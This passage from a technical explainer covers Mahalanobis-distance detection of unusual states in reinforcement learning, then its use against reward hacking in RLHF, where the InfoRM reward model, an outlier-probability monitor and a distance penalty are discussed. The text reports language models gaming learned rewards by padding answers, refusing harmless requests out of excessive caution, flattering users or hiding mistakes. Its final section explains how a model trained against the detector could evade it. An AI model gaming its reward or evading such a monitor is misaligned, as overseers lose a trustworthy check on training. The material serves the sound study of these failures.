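Keeping only the leading principal components can discard part of the signal, as it did in the earlier tests with house numbers. An unfamiliar game state could likewise deviate mainly in directions that hardly vary during normal play.

One safeguard that takes little compute is to score the discarded part separately by its squared length, with its own threshold. This squared length is the reconstruction error, which measures how badly the kept components reproduce the features.

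The policy network may also have lost the relevant information before the distance is computed. It learns to choose actions, so it can give similar features to two states that require the same action, even if one shows a broken sensor. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) instead computes the distance in a separate learned representation of the physical measurements and uses the result to switch between the learned controller and a second one. A false alarm then reduces performance somewhat but need not stop the system.

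### Faults that leave every state looking normal

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on nine kinds of artificial fault, using an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. One detector was a Mahalanobis distance with a ridge, computed from the states and actions themselves instead of from a network's features. Because scores change as the craft descends, they compared scores after a fault with normal scores from the same time steps.

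Several detectors recognized corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime well. Delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to actions remained difficult to detect. This is understandable for delays, because each delayed observation is a real state from a moment earlier, so a detector that checks one state at a time has almost no evidence of the delay.

Such a fault shows up in the relation between a state, an action and the next state, so a Mahalanobis detector for it can use all three as features. By the earlier identity for added features, including the next state increases d² by e²/v, where e is the error in predicting the next state linearly from the state and action, and v is that error's usual variance.

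For example, suppose the next speed is normally 0.9 times the current speed plus 0.5 times the thrust, with an error variance of 0.01. If the engine loses half its power, a thrust of 1 changes the speed by 0.25 less than predicted. This adds 0.25²/0.01 = 6.25 to d², even though the speeds and the thrust are each within their normal ranges. But if the true dynamics are nonlinear and a linear prediction normally has an error variance of 0.1, the same fault adds only about 0.6.

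A neural network that predicts the next state can model nonlinear dynamics. Mittag and colleagues included such a detector, which samples many predictions and uses the smallest error. Like using the smallest distance in MDX, using the smallest error reduces false alarms but misses some faults, because a faulty transition looks normal if even one prediction happens to be close to it. The benchmark covers one agent in one environment, so the detectors could rank differently elsewhere.

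### Reward hacking and a compressed reward model

The designer of a game usually writes its reward, but developers of language models often have to learn the reward from people's judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune the model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). People then compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

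The reward model only approximates human preferences. Reward hacking happens when the language model learns to write responses that get a high learned reward but that people would not prefer. For example, if the reward model associates length with quality, the language model may learn to pad its answers.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose finding such responses by their Mahalanobis distance. They compute it in the latent space of a special reward model, InfoRM, which squeezes each prompt and response into 128 or 256 numbers before predicting the reward. For each of these numbers, the network outputs a mean a and a standard deviation b, and draws a value from the corresponding Gaussian. Training rewards the network for predicting people's choices and charges it, for each number,

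β × ½(a² + b² − 1 − ln b²)

where β sets the strength of the compression. A number with a = 0 and b = 1 costs nothing, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the response. To carry information, the network has to move the mean or reduce the noise, and both cost something. It therefore has a reason to keep only what helps to predict preferences.

### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

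Miao and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to the latent vectors of responses from the SFT model, before reinforcement learning can distort them. During training, they compute d² for each new response and flag it if a chi-squared test gives a p-value below 1%. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

They tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. In every case, the responses they identified as hacked lay much farther from the SFT responses than the other new responses did. With a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In one comparison, the hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily in straight-line distance but were clearly separated in Mahalanobis distance. The hacked responses therefore probably deviate mainly in low-variance directions.

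The MOP is more useful as a trend than as an absolute number. With 128 Gaussian features and a covariance estimated from 1,000 SFT responses, the chi-squared test would flag about 14% of new SFT responses instead of the intended 1%. With 10,000 responses, it would flag about 1.4%. Miao and colleagues also remove distant SFT responses to make the rest look more Gaussian, which makes legitimate responses like the removed ones more likely to be flagged later. Scoring held-out, unfiltered SFT responses would give the right baseline.

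A sharp rise is still a useful signal to stop training. When Miao and colleagues used a standard reward model and stopped training early based on the MOP, the trained model did better than one trained with the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

### Subtracting the distance from the reward

The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probabilities that the new model and the SFT model give to each token, or piece of a word. Miao and colleagues argue that this is too strict, because it discourages new wording even when the content is good. They instead train the language model to maximize

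r − γd

where r is the learned reward, d is the Mahalanobis distance of the response in the latent space and γ is the strength of the penalty. They found that γ = 0.1 worked best.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred responses from the model with the distance penalty, counting a tie as half a win. Both models used InfoRM, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. "Helpful" prompts ask for ordinary assistance, and "harmless" prompts test whether the model avoids harmful answers.

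| Language model | Helpful, against no penalty | Harmless, against no penalty | Helpful, against KL penalty | Harmless, against KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.0% | 61.5% | 72.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 52.5% | 62.9% | 72.8% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.1% | 60.9% | 67.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.1% | 52.1% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmless prompts, where InfoRM without a penalty still showed some reward hacking. On helpful prompts, the KL penalty did a lot of damage, but the distance penalty did not. When the training prompts included fewer harmless ones, which makes hacking rarer, the advantage over no penalty shrank to 51% on helpful prompts and 54% on harmless ones.

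Against a standard reward model with no penalty, the full method won between 61% and 87% of comparisons on the same two sets of prompts. Much of that advantage comes from InfoRM rather than the distance.

### Is the penalty a form of caution?

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the penalty. Pessimistic reinforcement learning scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the preference data. Suppose the reward is a linear function θᵀs of the latent vector s, and the data confine θ to an ellipsoid around its estimate that is narrow in the directions where the compared responses differed a lot. The lowest possible reward for s is then the estimated reward minus a multiple of √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s), which is the Mahalanobis distance if the latent vectors have mean zero.

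The argument assumes that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the SFT model, so that their difference has covariance 2Σ. In practice, both responses answer the same prompt, so any part of the latent vector that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference. The comparisons therefore provide little information about how the reward depends on that part. But it can vary a lot across SFT responses, which makes the penalty small where the reward is uncertain. InfoRM's reward is also nonlinear. The theory makes the penalty plausible, but the experiments are stronger evidence for it.

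### Which responses count as hacked

GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses using instructions that listed three signs: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. These are real but fairly crude failures, so it isn't surprising that they look unlike the SFT responses. A fluent answer that flatters the user or hides a mistake could also earn too much reward, but none of the three signs describes it, so the results do not show that the distance would detect it.

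GPT-4 also judged the responses used to calculate the win rates. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work in which its judgements agreed well with people's, but the win rates would not reveal any preference that GPT-4 and the reward model share.

The outlier pattern also seems to depend on InfoRM. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the latent space of a standard reward model were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and they concluded that the MOP and the penalty apply only to InfoRM. That conclusion may be too strong, because they compared the two spaces visually, and a plot can hide deviations in low-variance directions. Comparing the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance in both spaces would show whether the method also works on a standard reward model. Until someone does this, it is not safe to assume that it does.

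### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The distance measures how unusual a response is, while reward hacking is a mismatch between the learned reward and what people want. A harmless response can be far from the SFT responses. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that the SFT model could not, some of its best answers may look like outliers, and penalizing distance would discourage that improvement.

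The opposite error, failing to detect reward hacking, is more worrying. A reward model can overrate a kind of response that was already common before reinforcement learning, and the distance stays small because the response is familiar. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), reinforcement learning made biased responses more common under three reward models designed to resist reward hacking, because all three preferred those responses. With InfoRM, the share of biased responses rose to as much as 59%.

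Compression can also remove information that a distance detector needs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) used InfoRM to train a model on mathematics, and the model's accuracy collapsed. Many solutions broke off early or left out the required format for the final answer. If InfoRM had discarded the information about format as irrelevant to preferences, a distance in its latent space could not detect the problem either. Neither of these 2026 papers tests the distance penalty, so whether it would have helped is unknown.

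### Training against the detector

When the Mahalanobis distance is a penalty in the training objective, and not just a way to monitor training, the language model is trained to produce any response with a high reward and a low distance, whether or not the response is good.

A linear reward shows what this can lead to. Let σᵣ be the standard deviation of the reward across SFT responses. Among all latent vectors at distance d from the SFT mean, the highest reward is the average reward plus σᵣd. After subtracting the penalty, the best achievable objective is

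average reward + (σᵣ − γ)d

If σᵣ is larger than γ, the objective keeps increasing with distance and the penalty never stops the drift. With σᵣ = 1 and γ = 0.1, each unit of distance in the best direction raises the reward by 1 and the penalty by only 0.1. If σᵣ is smaller than γ, the best response is at the mean. A penalty on d² would always stop the drift eventually, because it grows faster than the reward.

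The penalty works better in low-variance directions. Suppose the reward rises by 2 per unit along a direction in which SFT responses have a standard deviation of 0.01. Moving one standard deviation then raises the reward by only 0.02, so for large deviations the penalty exceeds the gain in reward. This may be why the penalty worked in the experiments, where the hacked responses seemed to deviate mainly in such directions. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real reward models are not linear and a language model cannot produce every latent vector.

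The penalty also favours responses that are unusually close to the mean. With 128 features, a typical SFT response has a distance of about 11.3 and therefore a penalty of 1.13 when γ = 0.1. A model could avoid almost all of this penalty by moving every response to the mean of the latent space. The MOP would then be zero, because it only counts responses that are too far away. The second, lower threshold suggested earlier would detect this.

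A low MOP is weak evidence that the penalty has stopped reward hacking, because the language model was trained to keep the Mahalanobis distance low. GPT-4's preferences are better evidence because they do not depend on that distance. Another check would be to measure the distance in the latent space of a second InfoRM, trained on different comparisons and never used to train the language model. If the distance rises there but stays low in the first InfoRM, the language model has probably learned to evade the detector.
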